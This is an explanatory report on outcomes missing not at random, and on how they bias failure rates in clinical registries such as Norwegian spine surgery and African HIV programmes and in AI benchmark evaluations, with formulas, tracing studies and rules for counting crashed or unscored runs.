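# Outcomes missing not at random in clinical registries and in AI evaluations

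## How missing outcomes distort a failure rate

A clinical registry is a continuing record of all patients with a given condition or treatment, including how they fared. Health services use registries to learn how often a treatment fails in ordinary practice, where nobody has hand-picked the patients. In an AI evaluation, evaluators give an AI system a list of tasks or questions, grade its output and report how often it was wrong. Both yield a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of cases (patients in a registry, tasks or questions in an evaluation). In both, some outcomes are never recorded, for example because a patient does not return a questionnaire or a program crashes before it prints an answer. The effect on the failure rate depends on which cases have missing outcomes.

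The Norwegian Registry for Spine Surgery (NORspine) is a typical registry. Werner, Grotle and colleagues (2021), in *A prognostic model for failure and worsening after lumbar microdiscectomy*, used it to study 11,081 patients who had surgery for a slipped disc in the lower back. Before the operation, each patient filled in the Oswestry Disability Index, ten questions about how far pain limits daily life, scored from 0 to 100 (the worst). Twelve months later the registry posted the same questions to patients' homes and sent one reminder to those who did not reply. The operation counted as a failure if the new score was at or above a cut-off, which was 18 for the quarter of patients who were least disabled before surgery, 29 for the middle half, and 34 for the most disabled quarter. These cut-offs roughly identify the patients who would call themselves unchanged or worse. By that definition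 1,779 operations failed. This is 24.1% of the 7,397 patients who answered, though the paper gives it as 24.1% of "the entire study population". Another 3,621 patients, about a third, did not reply.

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 AI models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules (which medicines the state subsidises, who qualifies for which vaccine). A program compares each reply with an answer key and counts only a full match as correct. Of the 137 questions that count towards the main score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave replies that the program could read to 135. It got 82.2% of those right, a failure rate of 17.8%. Epstein leaves the two unreadable replies out of the score.

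Both 24.1% and 17.8% are complete-case rates, meaning failure rates among only the cases with a recorded outcome. Few people choose this method deliberately. Carpenter and Smuk note in *Missing data* that statistical software uses it by default. In *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, Eriksson (2026) reviewed 61 studies based on patients' questionnaires, and 24 of them stated no strategy for missing data and so used complete cases without saying so.

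### The size of the error

Let m be the share of cases with a missing outcome, p1 the failure rate among the recorded cases and p0 the failure rate among the missing ones. The true rate p is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

p = (1 − m)·p1 + m·p0

The complete-case rate is simply p1. Its bias is the difference between p1 and the true rate:

p1 − p = p1 − (1 − m)·p1 − m·p0 = m·(p1 − p0)

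Suppose a registry holds 1,000 patients and is missing outcomes for 200 of them. Of the 800 patients with recorded outcomes, 80 (10%) failed. Of the 200 without, 60 (30%) failed. The true failure rate is 140 in 1,000, or 14%, but the registry reports 10%. The formula gives the same gap, 0.2 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.04, which is four percentage points too low.

The bias does not depend on the number of cases, so a registry ten times the size, with the same share missing, gets a much narrower margin of error around the same wrong rate. The bias is the missing share, m, multiplied by the difference in failure rate between the missing and observed cases, so it is small if either is small. In NORspine, m is about 0.33, so if the failure rate were ten points higher among patients who did not respond than among those who did, the published rate would be 3.3 points too low. For Claude Fable 5, m is 2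 in 137, and Epstein reports that counting both unreadable replies as wrong raises the failure rate only from 17.8% to 19.0%. Qwen 3.8 27B returned 67 empty replies out of 284, and Epstein gave it no score because the score would rest on a "biased subset" of the questions.

The same bias has a second form, which starts from how outcomes get into the record. Let failures have probability a of being recorded and successes probability b. Out of all cases, a share p·a are then recorded failures and a share (1 − p)·b are recorded successes. Divide one by the other to get the odds of failure in the record:

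observed odds = [p / (1 − p)] × (a / b) = true odds × (a / b)

If a registry of 1,000 patients has a true failure rate of 20% and records 60% of failures (a = 0.6) and 90% of successes (b = 0.9), it records 120 of its 200 failures and 720 of its 800 successes. The observed failure rate is therefore 120 in 840, or 14.3%. Multiplying the true odds of failure, 0.25, by a / b gives observed odds of 1 to 6, which is the same rate.

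The values of a and b affect the bias only through their ratio, so a high response rate does not ensure a small bias. The registry in the example has outcomes for 84% of its patients but still underestimates the true failure rate by more than a quarter. A registry that recorded half of its failures and half of its successes would have outcomes for only 50% of its patients, but its failure rate would be unbiased.

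The odds form also shows when a comparison is correct even though the rates themselves are biased. If two hospitals, or two AI models, have the same a/b, both sets of odds shrink by the same factor and the ratio between them stays correct. Carpenter and Smuk extend this to logistic regression, which models the odds. When the chance of a complete record depends only on the outcome, the regression's constant is wrong but its other coefficients are right. If a/b differs between the two groups, however, the comparison is biased too. Two models that both fail 20% of the time would appear to fail 20% and 14.3% of the time if a/b were 1 for the first and two thirds for the second.

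### Why an outcome goes missing

The standard vocabulary for the causes of missing data goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), he asked when an analyst may ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Statisticians have since sorted these processes into three classes.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when the chance that an outcome is missing does not depend on the case. The 1976 paper does not use this term, which came later, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* In a registry, this can happen when a sack of questionnaires burns in a post office van. In an evaluation, it can happen when a provider rejects a call because too many others arrived in the same minute. Epstein lost one reply this way. When outcomes are missing completely at random, p0 equals p1 apart from chance,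 and the complete-case rate is unbiased.

Outcomes are *missing at random* when the chance of a gap depends only on information that was recorded. Despite the name, such gaps can be very uneven across groups. In the figures from Werner and colleagues, about 60% of smokers returned the questionnaire against 71% of non-smokers, and smokers had 1.6 to 1.9 times the odds of failure, other things equal. Smokers are therefore under-represented among the respondents, which alone would make the respondents' failure rate too low. Patients without a long university education also failed more often, but they were over-represented among the respondents, which raises the rate. The outcomes would be missing at random if, among patients with the same smoking status, education, age and other recorded characteristics, those with bad backs answered as often as those with good ones. The complete-case rate would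 still be biased, but an analyst could correct it by calculating the rate in each group and weighting it by the group's share of all patients.

*SlopBench* (2026) scores AI models on repetitive writing. Only 1.15% of its outputs are missing, but one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, lacks 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs. Because the model and the type of task are recorded, these outputs are missing at random if, within each combination of model and task type, they were no worse than the others. Luna has no output for six of the 27 chat scenarios, so its performance on those six has to be estimated from the other 21.

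Outcomes are *missing not at random*, or non-ignorable, when whether an outcome is recorded depends on the outcome itself, even after allowing for everything recorded. Eriksson thinks this plausible for registry questionnaires, because patients whose health is deteriorating have less strength and motivation to fill them in. The reverse could also happen, since patients who feel fine may see no reason to reply. In an evaluation, an AI agent that is stuck on a task will often keep trying until its time runs out, so the difficulty that makes it fail also makes it time out. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of a test of agents at a computer terminal, graded the timed-out runs on whatever the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of them passed. An evaluator who dropped those runs would exclude a group with a failure rate of 88%.

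Which class applies is often a judgement call. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation sway AI models' yes-or-no verdicts, could not parse 7.09% of replies. The loss was uneven mostly because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, hedged at length in 22% of its replies. The paper calls this loss "roughly MAR" (missing at random). That may be right, but it requires that, on the same item and after the same conversation, the hedged replies would have split between yes and no as the plain ones did. A model probably hedges most when it is close to switching its verdict, so the hedged replies might have split differently.

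Missingness is "ignorable" if an analyst can estimate failure rates without modeling why outcomes are missing. Rubin showed that this is possible for an analyst who works from the likelihood (the probability of the data, seen as a function of the unknown rates) if two conditions hold. The data must be missing at random, and the unknowns that govern recording must be "distinct" from those that govern the outcomes, so that fixing one set puts no limit on the other. A missing case enters the likelihood as a sum over its two possible outcomes, with the probability of each multiplied by the probability that it goes unrecorded. If the probability of going unrecorded is the same for both outcomes, it factors out of the sum, leaving the chance of failure plus the chance of success, which is 1. The likelihood then splits into one factor for failure rates and another for recording, and the analyst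 can use the first alone.

Seaman and colleagues warn that practitioners may take "ignorable" to mean that they can ignore the fact that data are missing. The term has a much narrower meaning. The NORspine analyst would not need to explain why smokers fail to answer letters, but would still have to give smokers their proper weight.

### Why the recorded data cannot settle it

When each case has a single outcome, nobody can test from the recorded data whether outcomes are missing not at random. The registry discussed earlier has 80 recorded failures, 720 recorded successes and 200 blanks. If nothing else is known about the patients, each row below fits that record exactly.

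| Failures among the 200 missing | True failure rate | Share of failures recorded | Share of successes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 100% | 78% |
| 20 | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 60 | 14% | 57% | 84% |

Missing outcomes do not distort the failure rate in the middle row, but in the other two rows, whether an outcome is missing depends on the outcome itself. Adding more patients of the same sort would not help, because the probability of what the registry observes does not depend on p0.

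Even with recorded features such as age, we cannot tell from the observed data alone whether outcomes are missing at random. Molenberghs and colleagues gave a general method, which *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) restates, for replacing one account of the missing values with another without changing the distribution of the observed data. For a single outcome, we can start with any account in which missingness depends on the outcome, then assign the missing cases in each group defined by those features the failure rate of the recorded cases in that group. Outcomes are missing at random under the new account, and it fits the observed data equally well.

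Some weaker tests do exist. The differences in age and smoking between NORspine's respondents and non-respondents are far too large to be due to chance, so if age and smoking are related to recovery, its outcomes are not missing completely at random. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) proves that missing at random can be tested when two or more variables have missing values, as when a registry collects both a pain score and a disability score and either is sometimes missing. Even then, a test can refute the assumption but cannot confirm it.

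Estimating p0 requires information that the record lacks. Registries get it by tracing, which means seeking out some or all of the patients with missing outcomes. *Characteristics and outcomes of patients who did not respond* reports that an early check of this kind in NORspine found no difference in outcomes between patients who had answered and those who had not.

### When a blank is not a missing outcome

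An outcome can be blank because it does not exist. A patient who dies before the twelve-month questionnaire, for example, has no back pain at twelve months to record. The ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from the international body that harmonises drug regulation, therefore reserves the term missing data for values that would be meaningful for the question at hand but were not collected. To apply this definition, one must first specify the question. This report uses the term *target quantity* for the exact rate one wants to know, which statisticians call the estimand. Its definition includes which events count as failures and which cases the rate covers. The guideline is mainly about randomised trials, but ICH extends its principles to observational studies, which include registry studies.

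In one cancer trial, the share of missing outcomes, m, depends on how deaths are treated. Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, re-examined 686 patients whose cancer was compressing the spinal canal. At eight weeks, 248 had a quality-of-life score, 171 were alive without one, and 267 had died. If deaths count as missing outcomes, m is 64%. If the target is the rate of "poor quality of life or death", deaths are recorded failures and m is 25%. If the target is the rate of poor quality of life among patients still alive, deaths are excluded from the denominator and m is 41%. Pham and colleagues also describe a target based on the quality of life patients would have had if they had not died, but doubt that it is well defined in a disease like this one.

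None of these is always the correct target, but a rate among survivors can make a treatment look better than it is when the frailest patients die. *Handling missing values in patient-reported outcome data*, on another trial in advanced cancer, addresses this by reporting the average quality of life among patients alive at each treatment cycle alongside the probability of surviving that long.

Evaluators face the same choice even when they have every reply. In Epstein's results, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a readable reply to all 137 questions but declined to answer 20.4% of them. Its failure rate is 45.3% if declining counts as a failure, 24.8% if only a wrong answer does, and 31.2% if declined questions are excluded from the denominator. A clinic that passes declined questions to a doctor might reasonably care most about the 24.8% rate.

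In evaluations of AI agents, the usual question is how to count a run that crashes or times out. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes runs that ended in a service outage or a crashed test environment, and counts a timeout as a failure of the agent. Its target is how often an agent succeeds when the service and test environment work, so a crash leaves a missing outcome. *SkillsBench* (2026) gives zero to every run that ended without a scored result, whatever the cause. Its target is how often a run delivers a solved task, crashes included, so a crash is a failure. The choice makes little difference in *SkillsBench*, because only 78 of 9,396 runs lacked a score and they can change the overall success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. It matters much more in *Benchmarks as Software*, which leaves infrastructure errors out of its breakdown of agents' failures. Those errors make up roughly 27%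 of all trials, a little below the share of patients that NORspine lost.

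## What registries found when they traced missing patients

### How a registry loses an outcome

Most of NORspine's missing outcomes come from questionnaires that patients never sent back. Solberg, Sørlie and colleagues (2011), in *Would loss to follow-up bias the outcome evaluation of patients*, telephoned spine patients who had not replied and asked why. Of those they reached, 63% had forgotten, 17% were tired of questionnaires and 11% had been ill. Forgetting does not bias the failure rate if people forget regardless of how their backs are. Illness probably makes the rate too low, since sick patients are more likely to count as failures. But a bad result can also make patients keener to reply, which makes the rate too high. In Finland's spine registry, Klimko, Danner and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome measures after anterior cervical decompression and fusion surgery*, recorded late complications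 in 1.7% of the patients who completed every questionnaire and 0.5% of those who completed none.

Other registries record outcomes when patients attend a clinic, which can get more responses than sending letters. The hospital that Solberg and colleagues studied got answers from 88% of patients when it called them in for a two-year visit, and from 69% after it switched to letters. But patients have to be well enough to travel and often have to pay for transport. If the sickest and poorest stay away, the registry will underestimate the failure rate.

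Some patients move to another clinic without telling the old one. Most of these "silent transfers" are probably doing reasonably well. Chammartin, Zürcher and colleagues (2018), in *Outcomes of Patients Lost to Follow-up in African Antiretroviral Therapy Programs*, found that silent transfers were more common among HIV patients who had started treatment at a less advanced stage of the disease. Leaving these patients out of the analysis makes the estimated death rate too high. If failure means leaving treatment, the old clinic may count them as failures even though they are still being treated elsewhere, which makes the failure rate too high as well.

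When a patient dies at home and nobody informs the clinic, the clinic knows only that the patient has stopped coming. Jagnarine and Chalmers (2026), in *Strengthening human immunodeficiency virus surveillance through systematic data cleaning*, checked all 12,824 records in Guyana's national HIV registry and found that 1,308 belonged to people who had died, 454 to people who had moved away and 401 to people already in the registry under another entry. The unnoticed deaths had made mortality look too low and had also made it look as if more patients had dropped out of care. The cleaning reduced the share of records showing no current contact with a clinic from 43% to 32%.

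There are plausible reasons to expect bias in either direction, and often several apply to the same registry. To find out which effect is larger, researchers need to trace the missing patients.

### Spine patients in Norway

Solberg and colleagues traced the missing patients among 633 people who had lower back operations in Tromsø between 2000 and 2003. Two years after surgery, 142 of them (22%) had not responded to follow-up, even after one reminder. An interviewer looked them up in the national population register, telephone directories and hospital records, and reached 138, all of whom agreed to talk. Among both respondents and non-respondents, 91% said the operation had brought them at least some benefit, and 29% were on sick leave or a disability pension. Leg pain had fallen by 44 points on a 100-point scale among the non-respondents and by 40 among the respondents, a difference that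 could easily be due to chance.

The groups did differ in other ways. Non-respondents were slightly younger, and only 2 of the 142 had suffered a complication, against 29 of the 491 respondents. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but its tables and discussion agree on fewer.)

NORspine has since grown from that local registry into a national one, and non-response has increased. *Characteristics and outcomes of patients who did not respond* followed 474 patients who had surgery in 2015 and 2016 for a narrowed spinal canal in the lower back. At twelve months, 140 (30%) had not answered. The registry tried again by post and text message, and 64 replied. The 140 non-respondents were about five years younger than the respondents and more often smoked (30% against 21%), but had similar disability before surgery. Of the 64 who replied late, 70% called themselves completely recovered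 or much improved, compared with 79% of the respondents.

*Non-respondents do not bias outcome assessment after cervical spine surgery* (Ingebrigtsen, Aune and colleagues, 2022) covers 334 patients, 96 of whom did not respond at twelve months. Medical students who did not know the respondents' outcomes reached 76 of the 96 by telephone and interviewed 63. Those interviewed were younger than the respondents and twice as likely to have had an earlier neck operation. Their arm pain had improved by 2.8 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 3.3 for the respondents, and 77% reported a benefit, compared with 82% of the respondents.

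None of these differences in outcome is statistically significant, and all three papers conclude that the outcomes were missing at random, or nearly so. The samples are too small to support that conclusion. A standard calculation shows that the Tromsø study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap in failure rates of about nine percentage points, and that the two later studies had the same chance of detecting a gap of about 17. The neck study's own plan was even less sensitive. Ingebrigtsen and colleagues first calculated that they needed 21 patients per group to detect a 2.5-point difference in pain, which is three quarters of the operation's average benefit, and then tripled the number to be safe.

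Smaller differences between respondents and non-respondents could still matter. A Swedish analysis of 18,911 patients, described by Ingebrigtsen and colleagues, predicted non-respondents' outcomes from their recorded characteristics instead of tracing them. Their predicted success rates were 3 to 5 percentage points lower than respondents'. The Norwegian studies could hardly have detected a difference of that size. In the national reassessment, the failure rate was 21% among respondents, and the confidence interval for non-respondents ran from about 16% to 41%. With 30% of outcomes missing, the true overall failure rate could be roughly 20% to 27%. That range is reassuring if the concern is that the registry missed a disaster, but it is much less helpful for comparing two hospitals whose rates differ by a few points.

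Differences in timing also make these comparisons imperfect. The late repliers in the national study described their backs a median of 50 months after surgery, while the respondents had described theirs at 12 months. The Tromsø interviewer asked people to remember how they had felt about a year earlier. This may not matter much, because both papers cite evidence that spine patients' symptoms stay fairly stable after the first year.

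Klimko and colleagues avoided the timing problem by using an outcome that does not depend on patients' replies. Finland records every prescription drug purchase, so they could compare opioid purchases in the year after neck surgery for all 5,563 patients, 60% of whom had not answered the twelve-month questionnaire. Among first-time surgery patients who bought any opioids, the median amount was equivalent to 500 mg of morphine for non-respondents and 450 mg for full respondents, a difference that could again easily be due to chance. Because this comparison covers only patients who bought opioids, it leaves open whether non-respondents were more likely to need them.

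### HIV patients in sub-Saharan Africa

Antiretroviral drugs control HIV only while a patient keeps taking them, so treatment means returning to the clinic for life. When a patient is weeks or months overdue for an appointment and the staff do not know why, the clinic lists them as "lost to follow-up". Most of the worst-affected countries have no reliable death register for staff to check.

Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients*, studied 165,464 adults on treatment in four provinces of Zambia. Of these, 28,111 (17%) were lost, here meaning more than 90 days late. Health workers tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 lost patients. They searched paper files, telephoned, and visited homes, making at least three attempts for each person. They found out whether 2,163 of the patients were alive or dead, and 17% of those 2,163 had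 died.

Going by the deaths that the clinics already knew about, 1.9% of patients died within two years of starting treatment. With the traced deaths included, the figure was 7.0%. For patients who had started treatment recently it rose from 2.1% to 8.3%. (The correction is larger than one might expect from a 17% death rate among 17% of patients. The two-year figure follows people from the start of treatment, when deaths are most frequent, while many of the lost patients had already survived for years.)

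The uncorrected figures also ranked the provinces incorrectly. Eastern Province appeared to have the highest death rate, but after correction Western Province did. Corrected mortality was three times the recorded rate in Eastern Province and eight times in Lusaka. A comparison between groups is reliable despite missing outcomes only if the ratio a/b is the same in both, and it clearly differed between these provinces.

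Studies in other countries have found a pattern similar to Zambia's. Chammartin and colleagues pooled the individual records of 7,377 lost patients from nine tracing studies in eight countries. Four years after their last visit, 22% were known to have died, 23% were alive but had stopped treatment, 15% had moved to another programme without telling the original one, and 9% were still on treatment at the original programme, some of whom had been counted as lost because the clinic misfiled their records. Tracers could not find the remaining 32%. Two programmes, in Malawi and Mozambique, also supplied records of the patients they had kept. Within four years of starting treatment, 3.3% of those patients had died, compared with 20.6% of the lost patients.

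Those figures give a rough estimate of a and b. The two programmes kept 18,285 patients and lost 5,152, which implies about 600 deaths among the retained and 1,060 among the lost. Records from the retained patients alone would therefore include about 36% of the deaths and 81% of the survivors. That makes a/b about 0.45, so the recorded odds of death are less than half the true odds.

Earlier reviews found even higher mortality. *Mortality of Patients Lost to Follow-Up in Antiretroviral Treatment Programmes* (Brinkhof, Pujades-Rodriguez and Egger, 2009) pooled the studies then available, and in the African ones 46% of the patients whose fate was known had died. Part of the difference between this and the later 22% from Chammartin and colleagues reflects a real fall in mortality. *Outcomes of HIV-positive patients lost to follow-up in African treatment programmes* (Zürcher, Mooser and colleagues,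 2017) reviewed 32 studies and found that the odds of death among lost patients fell by about 14% with each calendar year, probably because people were starting treatment in better health. Another part of the difference comes from how the percentages were calculated. The 22% includes patients nobody found in its denominator, and the figure rises to 32% when only those found are counted.

Tracing found much more bias in these cohorts than in Norway, most likely because death itself keeps patients from attending appointments and so causes the gap in the record. By contrast, a Norwegian patient whose back still hurts can post a form about as easily as one whose back is better. The studies also measured different outcomes. Solberg and colleagues excluded patients who died before the two-year follow-up, so their study could not have found a bias like the one in Zambia.

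### Estimating the rate from a traced sample

Few registries have the resources to look for every missing patient. A registry can instead draw a random sample of the patients with missing outcomes and concentrate on finding those. It then uses the failure rate in the traced sample as its estimate of the unknown p0 in the formula p = (1 − m)·p1 + m·p0.

Take a programme with 10,000 patients that has lost 2,000 of them, so that m is 0.2. Of the 8,000 it retained, 3% died. It traces 200 of the lost and learns that 50 of them, or 25%, died. The estimate is

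0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 25% = 2.4% + 5.0% = 7.4%

The 7.4% death rate is about two and a half times the complete-case rate. Counting each traced patient as ten lost patients gives the same figure. The 50 traced deaths become 500, and adding the 240 deaths among retained patients gives 740 deaths in 10,000.

The second way also works when some patients were more likely to be selected than others. Each traced patient gets a weight of one divided by their chance of selection. Holmes and colleagues first drew 32 clinics from a network of 64, favouring large ones, and then drew lost patients within each clinic. If a clinic had a one in two chance of selection and a lost patient there had a one in ten chance, that patient would represent 20 lost patients.

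The patients to trace have to be chosen at random. If tracers start with those whose telephones still work, their sample may well be healthier than the missing patients as a whole. In Zambia, the researchers put the names in random order and gave them to each clinic in blocks of 25, so that a clinic that stopped early would still have tried to trace a random sample.

A traced sample adds sampling error of its own. If n1 is the number of recorded cases and n0 the number of traced ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

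(1 − m)² · p1(1 − p1)/n1 + m² · p0(1 − p0)/n0

In the example, the 200 traced patients account for 94% of the variance of the corrected rate, and the 8,000 retained patients for 6%. The corrected rate is 7.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 1.2 points, compared with plus or minus 0.4 for the complete-case rate of 3%. Tracing 400 patients would narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.9 points. Correction also widened the interval in Zambia, where it ran from 1.7% to 2.0% before and from 5.7% to 8.4% after. The corrected interval is nine times as wide, but the uncorrected one was far below the corrected rate.

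Patients who are still missing after a search are a harder problem, because a larger sample does not help. Holmes and colleagues could not find out what happened to a quarter of the people they looked for, and the share whose outcomes they did establish ranged from 54% to 93% across clinics. Applying the death rate among traced patients to everyone assumes that untraced patients died at the same rate. The two groups in Zambia had similar recorded characteristics, which is encouraging but does not show that their death rates were the same.

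The death rate among traced patients could be too high or too low. It would be too high if dead patients were easier to trace, because their families may still live at the old address while living patients have moved to another city for work. It would be too low if households often broke up after a death, making dead patients harder to trace. If a quarter of the sample in the worked example had stayed missing, and 50% of such untraceable patients had died instead of the 25% seen among those found, the overall death rate would be 8.7%. If only 5% of them had died, it would be 6.4%.

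Egger, Spycher and colleagues (2011) made a similar check in *Correcting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up*, on two Kenyan clinics that had lost 40% of their 8,977 patients. Outreach workers searched for 1,143 of the lost patients and found out what had happened to 621. Mortality was 20% among these and 2.2% among retained patients, which gives a corrected rate of about 9.5%. If mortality among the lost patients was actually 25% or 30%, the corrected rate would be 11.4% or 13.5%. All three rates are far above the 1.7% that the clinics would have reported without tracing, so in this case a correction is needed even though its exact size depends on the patients still missing.

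Better tracing leaves fewer outcomes to assume. Zürcher and colleagues found that the odds of success were about nine times as high for tracing with home visits as for telephoning alone, although the estimate is very imprecise. Chammartin and colleagues found that the longer a programme waited to trace patients, the more stayed missing. In the Norwegian reassessment, nearly half of the non-respondents whom the registry could contact never answered, and 38% of these smoked, against 20% of the late repliers. Patients who respond to a second or third approach therefore may not represent those who never respond.

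Finally, tracing only works if the outcome can still be learned. Relatives can usually give the date of a death years later, but nobody can measure last year's back pain. The equivalent of tracing in AI evaluation is a re-run, which produces a new outcome instead of recovering the old one.

### Why the missing share is a poor guide to the bias

The table shows the estimator's results for the studies that report a rate for both groups. The estimates assume that patients who stayed missing fared like those whom tracers found, except in the row for Malawi and Mozambique, where patients who stayed missing are not counted as deaths.

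| Patients | What counts as failure | Missing (m) | Rate among recorded | Rate among traced | Estimated rate for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower back, Tromsø | No benefit reported | 22% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Lower back, four Norwegian hospitals | Not much improved | 30% | 21% | 30% | 24% |
| Neck, Norway | No benefit reported | 29% | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| HIV, Malawi and Mozambique | Death within four years | 22% | 3.3% | 20.6% | 7.1% |
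| HIV, two Kenyan clinics | Death | 40% | 2.2% | 20.0% | 9.4% |

Outcomes were missing for 22% of patients both in Tromsø and in the programmes in Malawi and Mozambique (fourth row). The complete-case rate was about right in Tromsø but less than half the corrected rate in the two African programmes. The Finnish registry lacked answers from 60% of its patients, yet Klimko and colleagues found no difference in the outcomes they checked.

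Even in HIV treatment, a high share of lost patients need not mean many hidden deaths. *Outcomes of patients lost to follow‐up after antiretroviral therapy initiation* covers a rural part of South Africa where clinics lost 41% of patients within three years. Linking clinic records to a local population survey showed that, three years after being lost, about 49% of these patients had moved away, 38% had returned to care and 5% had died. The survey would have missed deaths among people who had left the area, so 5% is a minimum. But in another rural South African programme, *Outcomes After Being Lost to Follow-up Differ for Pregnant and Postpartum Women* reports that 12% of lost patients had died, and that the figure would be at most 24% even if every patient still missing had died.

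The direction of the bias can also change. Ingebrigtsen and colleagues cite a study of minimally invasive back surgery in which patients who had stopped replying reported more improvement than the rest, and a study of spinal fusion in which patients with incomplete follow-up did worse. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* found that southern African children and youth with HIV who were lost to follow-up had higher mortality than retained patients when researchers traced them in person, but lower mortality when researchers traced them by linking records.

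In the African HIV programmes, the two factors in the bias tend to offset each other. Egger and colleagues report that as the share of lost patients rises from 5% to 50%, estimated mortality among the lost falls from around 60% to 20%. They suggest that programmes with heavy losses may be losing many low-risk patients who have transferred somewhere more convenient. When a programme loses very few patients, most of them may have died.

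These findings undermine a rule of thumb, quoted by Solberg and colleagues, that losing less than 5% of patients is harmless and losing more than 20% probably causes bias. Tromsø lost 22% with no visible harm. One of the programmes that Egger and colleagues examined had lost just 2.8% of its patients and traced none of them. Egger and colleagues predicted, based on other programmes, that 61% of those lost had died, which would raise the programme's one-year mortality from 2.7% to 4.4%.

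## How evaluations drop cases after a run

A registry usually loses a patient because nobody hears from them again. When an evaluation loses a case, the evaluator nearly always has a log of what happened and often has most of the model's work. An *unscored case* is an evaluation case that ended without a verdict on the model. Whether unscored cases bias the failure rate depends on why they went unscored and on the evaluator's rule for handling them.

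### Where one case can lose its verdict

An AI agent is a model that can run commands on a computer and read the results. An agent might be asked to find and fix the fault that makes a shop's website charge the wrong prices, then finish with one line, in a set format, that names the cause. It works inside a container, a walled-off environment with its own memory limit. A second model, the grader, then compares the named cause with a reference answer.

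Each step the agent takes requires a call to the provider, the company that hosts the model, and a call can fail because the provider's servers are overloaded. This loss isn't random, even though the overload has nothing to do with the website, because harder tasks take more steps and so make more calls that can fail. If one call in a thousand fails and isn't retried, a run of 5 calls has a 0.5% chance of breaking off and a run of 200 calls has an 18% chance.

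The container can also crash, often because programs the agent started have used up the memory. Whether this happens depends on how the agent approaches the task, and therefore on the model.

The agent can also run out of time or tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). Which cases are lost this way almost certainly depends on how well the model was doing. Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, gave six models multiple-choice questions about Bazi, a Chinese system of reading a person's fortune from their time of birth. On average, all six wrote more reasoning text before wrong answers than before right ones. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, used about 7,500 tokens per question on questions that required interpreting a birth chart and 2,600 on those that only tested theory, and it got more of the chart questions wrong. The study has no record of a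 reply hitting the token limit, but a tighter limit would have cut off more wrong answers than right ones.

A model may refuse a task, or a safety filter may block its reply. Whether this happens seems to depend more on the task's subject than on its difficulty. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about language and literature, and then on reworded versions of most of them. Content filters blocked 47 of Claude Fable 5's replies to the reworded questions. Fable scored higher than any other model, so it might well have answered many of the blocked questions correctly.

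The agent might instead repair the website but explain the cause in a paragraph, so the program that looks for the final line finds nothing. Formatting errors like this can be unrelated to ability, but in Li and Huang's study, 258 of the 306 unusable answers came on the chart questions, which made up only 42% of the test and were harder than the other questions for every model.

Finally, the scoring program may be unable to extract a verdict from the grader's output. The fault is in the grading, but it probably occurs more often when the agent's answer is rambling or half right, which would make these losses non-random. Of the six kinds of loss, only server overload has a cause outside the task and the model, and even that affects long runs more.

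### What the crashed runs would have scored

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a February 2026 post from Anthropic, provides direct evidence about dead containers. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks at a computer terminal, under six resource settings. The strictest setting held each container to the resources the benchmark specifies for the task, and the loosest had no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of runs at the strictest setting to 0.5% at the loosest, and the success rate rose by six percentage points.

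Between the strictest setting and three times the specified resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed only within noise. The extra memory kept nearly four in every hundred runs from crashing, but few of those runs seem to have succeeded. Anthropic concludes that most of them would have failed anyway, because the agent was already taking a wrong approach when it hit the memory limit.

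That is plausible, but the evidence for it is not strong. If the saved runs had succeeded as often as the others, say 60% of the time, the overall success rate would have risen by only about two points, which noise could hide. If Anthropic is right, an evaluator who drops the crashed runs at the strictest setting overstates the model's success rate. For example, if 60% of all runs succeed, dropping the 5.8% that crashed would raise the reported rate to 63.7%.

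Beyond three times the resources, the pattern reversed, with success rising by almost four points while errors fell by only another 1.6. Runs saved from crashing could account for at most 1.6 points of that gain, so the rest must have come from runs that had failed without crashing under the tighter limits. With more memory, agents could install large software packages or run demanding tests, so some approaches that could not work before began to succeed.

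The resource limit therefore changes what the benchmark measures as well as how many runs crash. Success rates under tight limits and without limits are different target quantities, and no treatment of the crashed runs will turn one into the other. Limits also affect some models more than others. On one task, Anthropic found that some models begin by installing a full set of data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they have written any of the solution. A model that writes the mathematics itself from basic tools stays within the limit. The crash is logged as an infrastructure error, but the model's choice of method helped to cause it.

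### How settings decide the denominator

Many evaluators run their tests on Inspect, free software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* sets the principle that an unscored case counts against the model if the model failed, but not if the testing infrastructure or the grader did. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes settings that can override this principle.

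| What happens | What Inspect does by default | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers wrongly | Scores it 0 | Yes |
| The model's answer lacks the required format | Scores it 0 | Yes |
| The model returns nothing | Scores it 0, if the scoring program detects it | Yes |
| A content filter stops the model | Scores whatever the agent had produced | Yes |
| A call to the provider fails, or the container dies | Halts the whole run | No, if the evaluator lets the run continue |
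| The grader's verdict is unreadable | Marks the case as unscored | No |

UK AISI illustrates the rules with a run of four samples (its word for cases). The model gets the first right and the second wrong. The scoring code fails on the third, and the grader returns an unparseable verdict on the fourth. If the evaluator has set Inspect to continue after errors, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, because only two samples have a score.

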